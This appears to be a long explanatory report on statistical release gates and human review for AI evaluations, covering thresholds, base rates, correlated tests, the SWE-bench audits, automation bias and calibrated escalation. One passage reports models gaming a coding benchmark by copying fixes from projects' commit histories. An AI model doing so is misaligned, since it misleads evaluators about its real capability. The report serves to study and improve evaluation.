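Asking the model each question several times reduces the variance of its average score, but only up to a limit. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly across questions from 0 to 100%. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the variance by a third, and six reduce it by five ninths. More repeats can never reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from which questions are in the test.

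### Base rates

How often a verdict is correct depends on both error rates and on the *base rate*, the share of cases that are actually positive. *Sensitivity* is the share of positive cases that a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of negative cases that it does not flag.

Baygin and colleagues use a classifier with 68% sensitivity and 96% specificity. Among 100 positive and 100 negative cases, it raises 68 correct alarms and 4 false ones, so 94% of its alarms are right. If the same classifier, with the same threshold, is applied to 100 positive and 1,900 negative cases, only 5% of the cases are positive. It still raises 68 correct alarms but now raises 76 false ones, so fewer than 48% of its alarms are right.

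Under the cost rule, a gate's result can make no difference to the decision. Suppose a positive case is an unacceptable system and 5% of systems are unacceptable. After an alarm, the probability that the system is unacceptable is 47%, which is below the weekly update's cutoff of 80%, so the company should release the update anyway. Without an alarm, the probability is 32/1,856, or 1.7%, which is above the dangerous-capability cutoff of 0.1%, so the developer should still hold the model back. In both situations, the team needs another threshold or a better test.

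The share of correct alarms, called *precision*, is

sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)),

where s is the sensitivity, f is the false alarm rate (1 minus the specificity), and π is the base rate. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) compares this formula with measurements of one detector on three pools of data. In two of them, 100% and 82% of cases were positive, and the detector's precision averaged 95.5%. In the third, only 10.5% of cases were positive, and precision was 18.3%. The formula predicted 17.7%. The 95.5% had said little about the detector, since every alarm is correct when all cases are positive.

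Evaluators often build test sets with many positive cases because rare cases are hard to study. They can measure sensitivity and specificity on such a set, but they have to estimate the base rate from the systems or transcripts the gate will handle.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

The thresholds so far have been absolute. Under a relative threshold, a new version passes if it is no more than, say, three points worse than the previous one.

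A relative threshold is less sensitive to faults in the test. If 5 of the 100 test messages have wrong answer keys, correct answers to them count as errors. A model then has to sort 90 of the other 95 correctly, almost 95%, to reach an absolute threshold of 90. Comparing two versions is fairer, because both lose the same five points.

An absolute threshold on a judge model's score has a similar problem when the subject changes. In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to judge whether answers were faithful to the documents supplied with the question. They used the same threshold of 0.8 on 12 sets of questions. The correlation between GPT-4o's verdicts and the reference labels ranged from 0.04 (almost none) to 0.62. They recommend choosing a separate threshold for each domain.

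Relative thresholds allow gradual decline. If each version may score three points lower than the last, a model can lose 15 points over five updates without ever failing. In a dangerous-capability test, a relative threshold would similarly let a model's hacking ability grow a little with every release. Adding an absolute limit or comparing each version with a fixed older one prevents this.

Relative thresholds also need more data, because both scores contain sampling error. Zeloni and colleagues simulated pairs of versions in which the new version's true score was five points lower. A gate passed the new version if its observed score was no more than three points below the old version's. It wrongly passed 42% of these versions with 20 test cases and 29% with 200. The error rate remains high at 200 cases because the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points, while the true decline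 exceeds the margin by only two points.

Their own gate instead calculates the probability that the new version is more than three points worse. In its stricter setting, it passed 22% to 35% of the worse versions, depending on the number of cases, but it held back 24% to 49% of unchanged versions, compared with 18% to 44% for the simple gate. In its more lenient setting, it did not reliably stop more of the worse versions than the simple gate did, so much of the improvement came from the choice of cutoff.

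That choice doesn't quite match how they describe the two errors. They write that an unnecessary review takes up a consultant's time, whereas a missed decline causes a production incident. Yet by default, a version goes to a person only when the probability of a decline reaches 0.5, which is the right cutoff under the cost rule when the two errors are equally bad.

A paired comparison makes better use of the data. Because some questions are hard for both versions, Miller recommends running them on the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. The standard error of the average difference is

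√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r),

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is half what it would be for two separate sets of questions.

Miller also gives a formula for the sample size:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × V / δ².

In Miller's example, the smallest difference the team wants to detect (δ) is three points, and detecting it 80% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate takes 969 questions. The example assumes that the variance of the difference on a single question (V) is 1/9, with no randomness in the model's answers. Randomness raises the number of questions needed, though collecting several answers per question can offset part of the increase. On a test with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

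A three-point margin is therefore hard to enforce with tens to a few hundred cases, the range Zeloni and colleagues describe as typical. For paired tests this small, Bowyer and colleagues again recommend Bayesian intervals, because the standard intervals were far too narrow in their simulations.

The team must also decide what to do when the data are unclear. It can block a version only if it has good evidence of a decline, or pass a version only if it has good evidence that any decline is within the margin. On a small test, the first rule passes most versions and the second blocks most. Under the cost rule, the second is better when a false pass is much worse than a false block.

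### Gates that combine several statistics

Few release decisions depend on one number. Catapang proposes separate gates for performance, for legal and procedural requirements, and for environmental costs at each stage of development. One trigger is a difference of more than 0.1 between groups of users. In Catapang's example, a customer service model recommends refunds in 65% of cases for one group and 55% for another, a difference of exactly 0.1. With 100 customers in each group, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.04 to 0.24, so a second sample could easily fall on either side of the threshold. Every threshold in a combined gate adds sampling error of this kind.

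A common way to combine tests is to require a pass on all of them. This reduces false passes, but good models fail more often as the number of tests grows. If a good model passes each of 20 independent tests 95% of the time, it passes all 20 only 36% of the time.

*The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates what happens if a model needs to pass only some of the tests. In the main example, a bad model passes each test 30% of the time, a good model passes 95% of the time, and there are 100 bad models for every good one. The target is for 99% of accepted models to be good. Because bad models are so common, they must be accepted at no more than about one ten-thousandth of the rate of good ones. If the tests are independent, requiring 15 passes out of 20 meets this target and accepts nearly all the good models.

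Real tests are rarely independent, since a flaw that escapes one test will often escape similar ones. Pollanen represents this by giving the underlying scores a common correlation, separately among good models and among bad ones. If a model must pass every test, the 99% target requires:

| Correlation | Tests needed | Good models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

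Adding more tests of the same kind is therefore an inefficient way to gain confidence. Pollanen also works through a case with 500 versions of a model, of which 10 are good, and 12 tests that each version must pass. With a correlation of 0.2, an average of 0.4 bad versions pass. With a correlation of 0.4, the average rises to 4.3, and only 62% of the versions that pass are good. A team that assumed the wrong correlation would not see the error in the test results.

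These figures come from a simplified model, not from measurements of real gates. It assumes that every test has the same error rates and that the correlation between tests has a single shared source. A team could avoid those assumptions by testing its gate on models it already knows are good or bad. But to confirm the 99% target this way, while choosing among 20 candidate gates for one that passes at least 30% of good models, it would need about 221,000 bad models, even if the gate stopped every one. A team with a few hundred models can't verify such a target statistically, but it can still compare gates under a range of plausible correlations and choose tests that are likely to fail for different reasons.

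Requiring only some passes makes sense when the tests measure the same quality. Pollanen warns against using this rule to waive requirements that are individually mandatory. A high score for helpfulness shouldn't make up for leaking customers' personal data, and a weighted average can also hide such a failure. Zeloni and colleagues built a gate that blocks on certain failures, including leaked personal data, whatever the other scores are. It also never treats missing evidence as a pass. If a judge model returns an invalid score, the gate marks that check as failed and sends the case to a person.

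## What human reviewers catch and where they err

A team that sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer assumes the reviewer will notice what the automated check missed. Reviewers of AI coding tests have caught serious faults this way but have also overlooked some, and experts often disagree about the same case.

### Correct answers that failed

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024 and that AI developers widely used to report progress. Each problem comes from an issue (a bug report or request) that someone filed with one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code to pass tests it never sees. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that nothing else has broken. The model solves the problem only if its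 code passes every test.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked the faults they flagged. The reviewers concluded that at least 82 of the problems (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

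In 49 of the 82, the tests required one specific implementation. For example, the tests for one problem import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions. A working solution that uses any other name fails immediately. In another 26, the tests checked for more than the description specified. One description covers a single bug, but the original programmer had fixed three together, and the tests cover all three. The remaining seven had miscellaneous faults.

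These faults cause false blocks and change what the overall score means. A model that solved every other problem and none of these 82 would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so a reader who took 100% as the ceiling would have greatly overestimated the room for improvement.

Earlier human reviewers had missed these faults. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove unfair tests and unclear descriptions. The later reviewers had the advantage of knowing which problems a strong model kept failing.

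That advantage also limits the audit's findings. A test that is too lenient passes wrong solutions, so the problem looks easy and is left out of a sample of frequent failures. The engineers could therefore find false blocks much more easily than false passes, and the 59.4% can't be applied to the other 362 problems.

### Wrong answers that passed

Checking only the failures biases a score upward, even if every correction is right. Suppose the company's bug-fixing model solves 72 of 100 bugs, just below the threshold of 75. The engineers reread the 28 failures, find four correct repairs that the tests rejected, and raise the score to 76. If the tests also accepted four wrong repairs, the right score is still 72, but the engineers missed those repairs because they didn't reread the passes.

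Reviewing only a model's failures can raise its score but not lower it, so a developer who wants a high score is tempted to check only those. A developer who wants a low score on a hacking test is tempted to reread only the successful attacks for reasons not to count them, which can only lower the score. In both cases, the reviewers look for errors only where a correction would help the model pass.

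METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) looked at passes on the same benchmark. METR, which measures AI capabilities, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three of the benchmark's 12 projects without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. Even after adjusting for inconsistent reviewing, METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed.

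Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but did not meet the project's standards of style and clarity. The latter are false passes if the company wants code it can merge without further work, but not if it only wants the bug fixed. METR points out that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

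The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. They found a valid change for only one issue. This result may not conflict with OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI had selected the problems where unfair tests were most likely. The METR sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for its rate of 3.7% (one issue in 27) extends to about 19%.

A model's finished code does not always show how the model produced it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description does not mention. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter appeared in about version 4.1 of the software, which it had evidently learned in training. A reviewer who read only the code would have had no reason to doubt the correct solution.

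Other models found the answer during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped a related test, SWE-Bench Pro, from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. A copied fix passes the tests because it is the real fix, so an evaluator has to examine the model's actions as well as its output to detect the copying.

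### How consistent expert reviewers are

METR tested the maintainers who served as its reviewers by including 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The rejections were mostly near misses, since the maintainers rated about 85% of these changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. The maintainers lacked the automated checks they normally use, so the 68% figure may understate how consistent they are in ordinary work.

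METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 50%. This assumes that reviewers sometimes reject good work but never accept bad work. More generally, let s be the share of acceptable changes that reviewers accept, f the share of unacceptable changes that they accept, and a the share that they accept overall. The true share of acceptable changes is then

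g = (a − f) / (s − f).

With s = 0.68 and a = 0.34, g is 50% if f is zero and 41% if f is 10%. The changes that failed the tests suggest that f is small, and if it is 3.7%, g is 47%. But code that fails its tests is probably easier to reject than code that passes and is subtly wrong, so f may be higher for the subtly wrong code, which matters most. The estimate of s is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% interval is about 54% to 80%, so even if f is zero, g could be anywhere from 43% to 63%.

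Auditors also disagree about whole benchmarks. After its first audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. A separate audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since OpenAI also counts tasks that are solvable but have tests that are too lenient.

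### Agreement with interpretability scores

Researchers who use a language model to score explanations of features often ask people to score a sample as well. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that explains what activates a feature, what the feature makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. A feature might respond to words about cats and promote words such as "cute". A judge model rates the proposed connection from 1 to 5, and an explanation passes with a score of 4 or higher.

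Two researchers rated 40 of these explanations without seeing the judge's scores or each other's. They agreed on whether an explanation should pass in 92.5% of cases (kappa 0.826). One researcher's verdicts matched the judge's on 38 of the 40, and the other's on 37. This is good evidence that the judge's verdicts resemble those of experts, although 37 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of agreement from about 80% to 97%.

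The researchers agreed less often when labelling each connection as equivalent (the input and output share one concept), a shift (they differ but are related) or a break (they have no clear relation). They gave the same label in only 70% of cases, with a kappa of 0.576. Liu and colleagues report that 70.7% of features with reliable input and output explanations fall outside the equivalent category. The high agreement on passes doesn't support this claim, which depends on a model's use of the same three labels.

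Two judge models agreed less often than the people did. When GPT-5.6 Sol re-rated all 250 features that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had rated, their pass verdicts matched for 80.4% of them. The choice of judge therefore affects which features pass, but this doesn't prove that people are more consistent, because the samples differ.

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with three people. For each of 30 features, each person read passages that activated the feature, wrote an explanation, and predicted whether the feature would be active in 15 new passages. On average, 97.3% of each person's 450 predictions matched the model's. But the human and model scores calculated from these predictions had an average correlation of only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three people.

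Both figures can be right because the match rate counts predictions, while the correlation depends on how the scores vary between features. A match rate of 97.3% leaves about 12 differences in 450 predictions. Suppose each falls on a different feature. When two yes-or-no predictions differ, one is right and the other is wrong, so on those 12 features the scores differ by one correct answer out of 15. On the other 18 they are identical. If the two sets of scores have the same average and the same standard deviation, s correct answers, their correlation is

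r = 1 − (12/30) / (2s²).

If the features' scores vary widely, with s = 3, the correlation is 0.98. If nearly all the features score 13, 14 or 15, s might be 0.9, and the same 12 differences reduce the correlation to 0.75. Scores in the main experiment averaged about 0.92 for most of the autoencoders, so a narrow spread is the likely explanation.

The lower figure matters more for a gate on individual features. With a threshold of 0.90, a feature needs 14 correct answers out of 15, so a single different answer can change whether it passes. Averages over many features are steadier, but they can also cross a threshold when the judge changes. When Jin and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the judge, the ranking of five autoencoder designs stayed the same, but one design's average fell from 0.912 to 0.903. With a threshold of 0.91, that design would have passed under GPT-5-mini and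 failed under GPT-5.

Some comparisons are too coarse to show whether human and AI raters agree on individual cases. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) had people and GPT-4o sort the same 100 features into three categories, and both put nearly identical shares in each. Two raters could do that and still disagree about many of the features, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. Shi, Li and colleagues also found that most human and GPT-4o ratings on a five-point scale differed by less than two points. But if the pass mark is 4, a 3 and a 4 lead to opposite verdicts.

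Even perfect agreement between people and the model would show only that the model can replace a person at the task. The score could still be invalid, because the task may not reveal anything the network has learned. People who see the same passages as the model can use the same giveaways, such as the middle token in Neuronpedia's examples. They would probably also agree that "adjectives of size" fits the random network's feature for "small".

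### Automation bias, fatigue and pressure

All of this assumes that reviewers form their own opinions. *Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to a machine's output, and *anchoring* is the tendency to shift one's own estimate towards a displayed number. Both make human review seem more reliable than it is, because they increase agreement with the automated result without improving accuracy.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro offers a suggestive comparison of two ways to review the 286 tasks, out of 731, that an automated filter had flagged. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement, marking 200 tasks as broken. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before looking at the automated analysis. They marked 249 as broken. The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete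 solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the other review.

Automation bias would produce this pattern, since someone who starts from a summary is likely to check the faults it lists and not look for others. But five people may also find more faults than one person, and the engineers had special training for the task. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

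A team can measure the bias by giving reviewers cases with known faults and showing a false "pass" verdict on a random half of them. If reviewers catch 80% of the faults without the verdict and 50% with it, the 30-point drop is the effect of showing it. With about 36 cases in each half, a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect a drop that large 80% of the time.

Reviewers don't always defer to an automated grader. METR told its maintainers that the changes had passed one, and the maintainers still rejected many. They were experts on the code, and METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) cites considerable evidence that people rely too much on automated advice, especially when they lack the time, expertise or incentive to check it.

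A heavy workload makes careful checking less likely. Hullman describes a vicious circle in scientific peer review, in which overloaded reviewers become less consistent, which encourages authors to submit more weak papers. Reviewers may also skip available evidence. In an analysis of 201 journal articles that Hullman cites, only 14% had a review that mentioned looking at the study's pre-registration. Some reviewers may have looked without mentioning it, but an editor would have no way to know.

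Deadlines also give reviewers a reason to pass a model, because anyone who blocks a release hears complaints the same day, while the harm from a false pass may appear months later and fall on someone else. Suppose the two errors are equally bad for the company, so it should block any model that is more than 50% likely to be unacceptable. If a false block is ten times as bad for the reviewer as a false pass, the rule for setting thresholds puts the reviewer's own cutoff at 10/11, or about 91%. A reviewer who follows these incentives will pass some models that they correctly judge to be probably unacceptable.

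### A review procedure

The engineers in the SWE-Bench Pro audit followed a procedure that addresses several of these problems. OpenAI trained them on the purpose of the test, the types of fault and the difficult cases. They judged each task from the problem, the tests and the reference solution before consulting the automated analysis. They then gave each task a label and a severity rating based on concrete evidence, and sent disagreements and uncertain cases for further review.

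The company with the bug-fixing model could adapt this procedure, starting with a written rubric covering what counts as a fix, whether poor style is a reason to reject, and how to handle ambiguous bug reports. The two researchers in Liu and colleagues' study agreed well on whether an explanation was plausible but less well on the type of connection. Trying the rubric on a few cases before the real review would show which parts need clearer wording.

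The reviewers should then judge each repair before they see the test verdict, the overall score or the name of the model. They need to see the score eventually, but if they record a judgement first and are allowed to revise it afterwards, the company can count how often they switch to the machine's verdict and how often the switch was right. These counts give it an ongoing measure of automation bias with little extra work.

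Two people should review each case separately. If each misses 30% of faults, and their errors are independent, both will miss 9%. But reviewers who have the same training, or who have seen the same displayed verdict, tend to miss the same things. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 19.5%. The team also has to decide what happens when the reviewers disagree. If a flag from either one is enough to reject a repair, and each wrongly flags 10% of good repairs, up to 19% of good repairs will fail. Sending disagreements to a third person avoids this, but takes more time.

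The company should mix in cases whose answers it already knows, as METR did with its 47 merged changes, to measure how often reviewers reject good work and accept bad work. The bad cases should include subtle faults that pass the tests. A reviewer who catches all 20 planted faults could still be missing up to 14% of such faults, by the one-sided 95% bound, so the company needs to combine results from several reviews. If it spreads the planted cases through the day, it can also see whether accuracy falls as reviewers tire.

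Passes and failures need equal scrutiny. Suppose the model solves 80 of the 100 bugs, and the company reviews all 20 failures and a random 20 of the passes. Reviewers find that three of the failures were correct and two of the passes were wrong. The corrected score is

80 × (18/20) + 20 × (3/20) = 72 + 3 = 75.

A team that reviewed only the failures would have reported 83. The 75 is still a rough estimate, because reviewers checked only one in four passes. Finding two wrong answers in 20 is compatible with a false pass rate of about 3% to 30%, which puts the corrected score between 59 and 81. In this example, the company should spend any extra reviewing time on the passes.

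Reviewers should also write down their reasons. The METR maintainers recorded why they rejected each change, so readers can separate code that failed to fix the problem from code that was merely untidy. Written reasons make it possible to apply the rubric consistently and to notice when a reviewer rejects one model for a flaw they overlooked in another.

### The case against automated signals, and the reply

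Even with a careful procedure, it is an open question whether reviewers should see automated signals at all. Hullman distinguishes two uses of AI tools in reviewing scientific papers. *Integrity filtering* checks basic requirements, such as whether the cited papers exist and the code reproduces the reported results. *Epistemic filtering* uses signals such as pre-registration or robustness to judge how good the science is. Hullman accepts that current AI systems suit the first use but argues that researchers have not justified the second.

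Hullman rejects the common defense that the signals do no harm if a person makes the final decision. Anything a tool highlights or ranks directs the reviewer's attention towards some issues and away from others, even if the reviewer rejects its advice. Authors then put their effort into whatever the tool measures. If the designers of a signal can't explain how it should affect a decision, there is little reason to expect the average reviewer to know.

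One of Hullman's examples is a *multiverse analysis*, in which researchers repeat an analysis under many reasonable choices. If 80% of the versions give the same result, a reviewer may wrongly conclude that the claim is 80% likely to be true. The versions are not random samples from any population, and they may all share the same measurement error. Reviewers can make the same mistake with an interpretability score of 0.85 by reading it as an 85% chance that the explanation is correct.

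Instead of a ban, Hullman proposes that designers state what a signal is supposed to reveal, which decision it should inform, under what assumptions it helps, and how reviewers might misread it or authors might adapt to it. Designers can then test the signal's value by comparing the best decision made with it to the best decision made without it. Hullman tried this with a statistical model fitted to psychology studies. Knowing that a result was statistically significant, or that an exact replication had succeeded, helped to identify studies with a strong signal relative to the noise, but neither fact improved decisions about whether the reported effect had the right direction.

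The main reason to keep automated signals is the amount of work human review takes. Hullman acknowledges this for scientific journals, which face a flood of submissions, and the benchmark audits show it too. Reviewing each of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro five times would have taken 3,655 reviews. OpenAI reduced this to 1,430 by having the engineers review only the 286 tasks that its filter had flagged.

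Neither the engineers nor the agents reviewed the other 445 tasks in depth, so any faults that the filter missed stayed hidden. The engineers could have estimated how many of these tasks were broken by reviewing a random sample. If they had reviewed 60 and found none broken, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of broken tasks among the 445 would have been about 5%, or some 22 tasks.

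## Deciding which results a person must see

When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, its engineers read only the tasks that an automated filter had flagged. Any team with more results than its reviewers can read has to choose which ones they will read, and the reviewers will miss any errors in the rest.

### Four arrangements

A team can rely on a gate alone, have a person judge every result, use the gate but send only some results to a person (*escalation*), or show the gate's verdict to a reviewer as advice.

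A gate without human review suits results that arrive in large numbers, as long as mistakes are easy to undo and the team has checked the statistic against human judgement. The weekly message sorter fits, because the company can reverse a bad update within an hour. Nobody overrides individual verdicts, but an engineer who disagrees with the gate can propose a different rule for later updates.

A person should review every result when the decisions are few and have serious or permanent consequences, or when a statistic is new and nobody has reason to trust it yet. For example, a developer that releases three models a year can have experts read all the evidence on dangerous capabilities. The reviewer makes the decision, using the score as one piece of evidence among others.

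An advisory gate, which the reviewer can overrule in either direction, makes sense when it finds things people overlook, such as a failed test deep in a log. It saves little time if reviewers still examine each case properly. If they mostly confirm the displayed verdict, as automation bias would lead them to, the gate is in effect deciding alone while the team believes people are reviewing the results.

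Escalation works well when there are many results and the statistic is reliable at the extremes but not in the middle. Which results to escalate also depends on the stakes, not only the score. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that work across several organisations, leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and sends irreversible, high-impact, unfamiliar or low-confidence actions to a person.

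Different scores within one evaluation may need different amounts of human review. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), most of the judges' scores had a stable ratio to human scores, so a simple correction could align them. The safety scores differed most from human judgement, and the paper recommends that people validate them.

### Who may override whom

A team also has to decide whether reviewers can only turn a pass into a fail or can also turn a fail into a pass. Suppose 800 of 1,000 feature explanations are good and 200 are bad. The automated gate blocks 10% of the good ones and passes 20% of the bad ones. Reviewers judge both kinds correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent of the gate's.

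| Reviewers may | Explanations they read | False passes | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Only tighten | 760 | 4 | 152 |
| Only relax | 240 | 56 | 8 |
| Do both | 1,000 | 20 | 80 |

If reviewers can only block explanations that the gate passed, a bad explanation has to get past both the gate and a person, so false passes fall by 90%. But a good explanation also has to get past both, so false blocks nearly double. If reviewers can only pass explanations that the gate blocked, false blocks fall and false passes rise. If they can do both, their decisions replace the gate's, and the results are exactly as good as their judgement.

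Letting reviewers change a pass to a fail, but not a fail to a pass, is a sensible rule for dangerous-capability tests because a false pass is much worse than a false fail. The rule also protects reviewers from deadline pressure, since they can't overturn a fail. But it stops them from correcting a fail caused by a faulty test. Under this rule, a reviewer who noticed that a SWE-bench test required a function name the task never mentioned would have had to leave the correct solution marked as a failure.

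One compromise is to let any reviewer tighten a verdict but require a written reason and a second person's agreement to relax one. The rules can forbid relaxing the verdict for some failures, such as leaked personal data. Reviewers also need the means to enforce their verdicts, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists the authority to stop or roll back an agent's actions among its controls.

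### Two thresholds and an audit

Teams usually build escalation by setting two thresholds on one statistic. With thresholds of 0.60 and 0.85, for example, explanations that score 0.85 or more pass automatically, those below 0.60 fail automatically, and a person decides the rest. A person also checks a random sample of the automatic verdicts, because otherwise nobody would notice a bad explanation that scored high.

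The costs of the errors determine how wide the band should be. Let q again be the probability that a case is bad, and let c_review be the cost of one review. An automatic pass is cheaper than a review when q × c_pass < c_review, and an automatic fail is cheaper when (1 − q) × c_block < c_review. A person should therefore see the cases where

c_review/c_pass < q < 1 − c_review/c_block.

A case is worth sending to a person when the review costs less than the expected cost of either passing or blocking the case automatically. If a review costs $5, a false pass $100 and a false block $20, the cases worth reviewing are those with a 5% to 75% chance of being bad. If a review costs more than about $17 and the other costs stay the same, no case is worth reviewing. This rule assumes that reviewers are always right, so the range should be narrower when they are less reliable.

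Suppose that of 1,000 explanations, 600 pass automatically, 250 fail automatically, and 150 go to a person, who also audits a random 60 of the 600 passes. At five minutes each, the person's 210 readings would take 17.5 hours, compared with about 83 hours for reading all 1,000.

If the audit finds no bad explanations in its sample of 60, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate among the 600 automatic passes is about 5%, so up to 30 of them could still be bad. One bad explanation in the sample would raise the bound to 7.7%, or 46 explanations. To lower the bound to 1%, the auditor would have to read 299 explanations without finding a bad one, or somewhat fewer because the batch has only 600. The extra readings would take up to 20 hours.

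These bounds assume that the auditor recognises every bad explanation. If the auditor catches only 70% of them and finds none in 60 readings, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 4.9% to 7%, and the possible number of bad explanations rises from 30 to 42.

Nobody has looked at the 250 automatic fails, so the team doesn't know how many are false blocks. Auditing 60 of them would take another five hours. If all 60 deserved to fail, the same 5% bound would mean that the 250 included at most about 12 good explanations. The audit would bring the total to 22.5 hours, little more than a quarter of the time a full review would take.

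The team should decide beforehand what to do if an audit finds errors. Raising the upper threshold, or reading all 600 cases if the errors are serious, is better than correcting only the errors found, which would leave similar ones among the unaudited cases.

### Escalation with a guaranteed level of agreement

An audit measures the error rate after the team has chosen its thresholds. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose the threshold so that the error rate is unlikely to exceed a limit in the first place. Their judge model compares two responses and predicts which one most people would prefer. It also produces a confidence between 0 and 1, and the system accepts its verdict only if the confidence is at least λ. The aim is to choose λ so that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

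P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement.

The method needs a calibration set, a sample of cases that people have already labelled. It begins with a very strict λ, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases accepted at that λ. It uses this count to calculate an exact binomial upper bound on the true rate of disagreement. It then lowers λ step by step and stops before the bound exceeds α.

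Suppose α and δ are both 10%. At one value of λ, the system accepts 200 calibration cases and the judge is wrong on 12. The upper bound on the error rate is about 8.8%, which is below α, so λ can go lower. At the next value, the system accepts 250 cases and the judge is wrong on 20. The observed error rate is 8%, but the upper bound is 10.7%, which is above α, so the method keeps the earlier value.

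Jung and colleagues tested the method on summaries of online posts, with 500 calibration cases and a target of 90% agreement. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it reached the target 90.8% of the time, consistent with the guarantee of at least 90% when δ = 10%, and gave verdicts on 55.7% of cases. Choosing λ from GPT-4's observed error rate, without the upper bound, gave verdicts on a similar share of cases (57.7%) but reached the target only 47.5% of the time. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever it was at least 90% confident reached the target in 42% of the splits. On chatbot conversations with a target of 85%, the method reached the target 91.0% of the time and gave verdicts on 63.2% of cases.

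Coverage depends on how well the judge's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Jung and colleagues found that models tended to be overconfident, both when asked to state their confidence as a number and when it was measured by the probability they assigned to their answer. They instead showed the judge a few examples of one annotator's choices, repeated this with examples from up to five annotators, and averaged the resulting probabilities. This halved GPT-4's calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

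In their system, an uncertain case goes from a cheap model to a stronger one, and if no model is confident enough, the case gets no verdict. A team could send these cases to a person, but people are likely to find them hard too. On average, 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on the cases without a verdict, compared with 90.2% on the rest. A reviewer's accuracy on ordinary cases would therefore overstate their accuracy on cases without a verdict.

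The guarantee covers the accepted cases only as a group, so a particular kind of case can have a much higher error rate. It is also for agreement with people, who may be wrong, and it holds only if the calibration cases come from the same source as the new ones.

Later work extends the method to other kinds of verdict. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) chooses among several responses by first making a shortlist that probably includes the one people prefer. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, apply the method to judging whether factual answers are correct. If their judge is uncertain, it searches the web and tries again under a second calibrated threshold. If it is still uncertain, it flags the case for human review, which the researchers did not carry out. Their proof applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the standard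 procedure searches many pairs for the one that accepts the most cases. They therefore also report a stricter version that corrects for the search.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested escalation with current models but without this formal guarantee. They accepted the verdict of Jev, the commercial model that Chen had used as a scorer, when its confidence was at least 0.9. Otherwise they used GPT-6 Astra, which was not given Jev's answer. On 1,610 new pairs of responses, the combination was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, and cost 41% as much. The combination could beat the stronger model because the two models made some different mistakes, but escalation could not correct the mistakes they shared.

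They also compared two ways of setting the threshold from about 100 labelled cases. The risk of losing more than two points of accuracy was about 45% when they relied on the observed loss and about 5% when they used a lower confidence bound.

### Correcting an average with a few human labels

Sometimes a team does not need a verdict on each case, only the overall share that is good. *Prediction-powered inference* estimates this share from many automatic verdicts and corrects it with a small human-labelled sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the estimator for an average as

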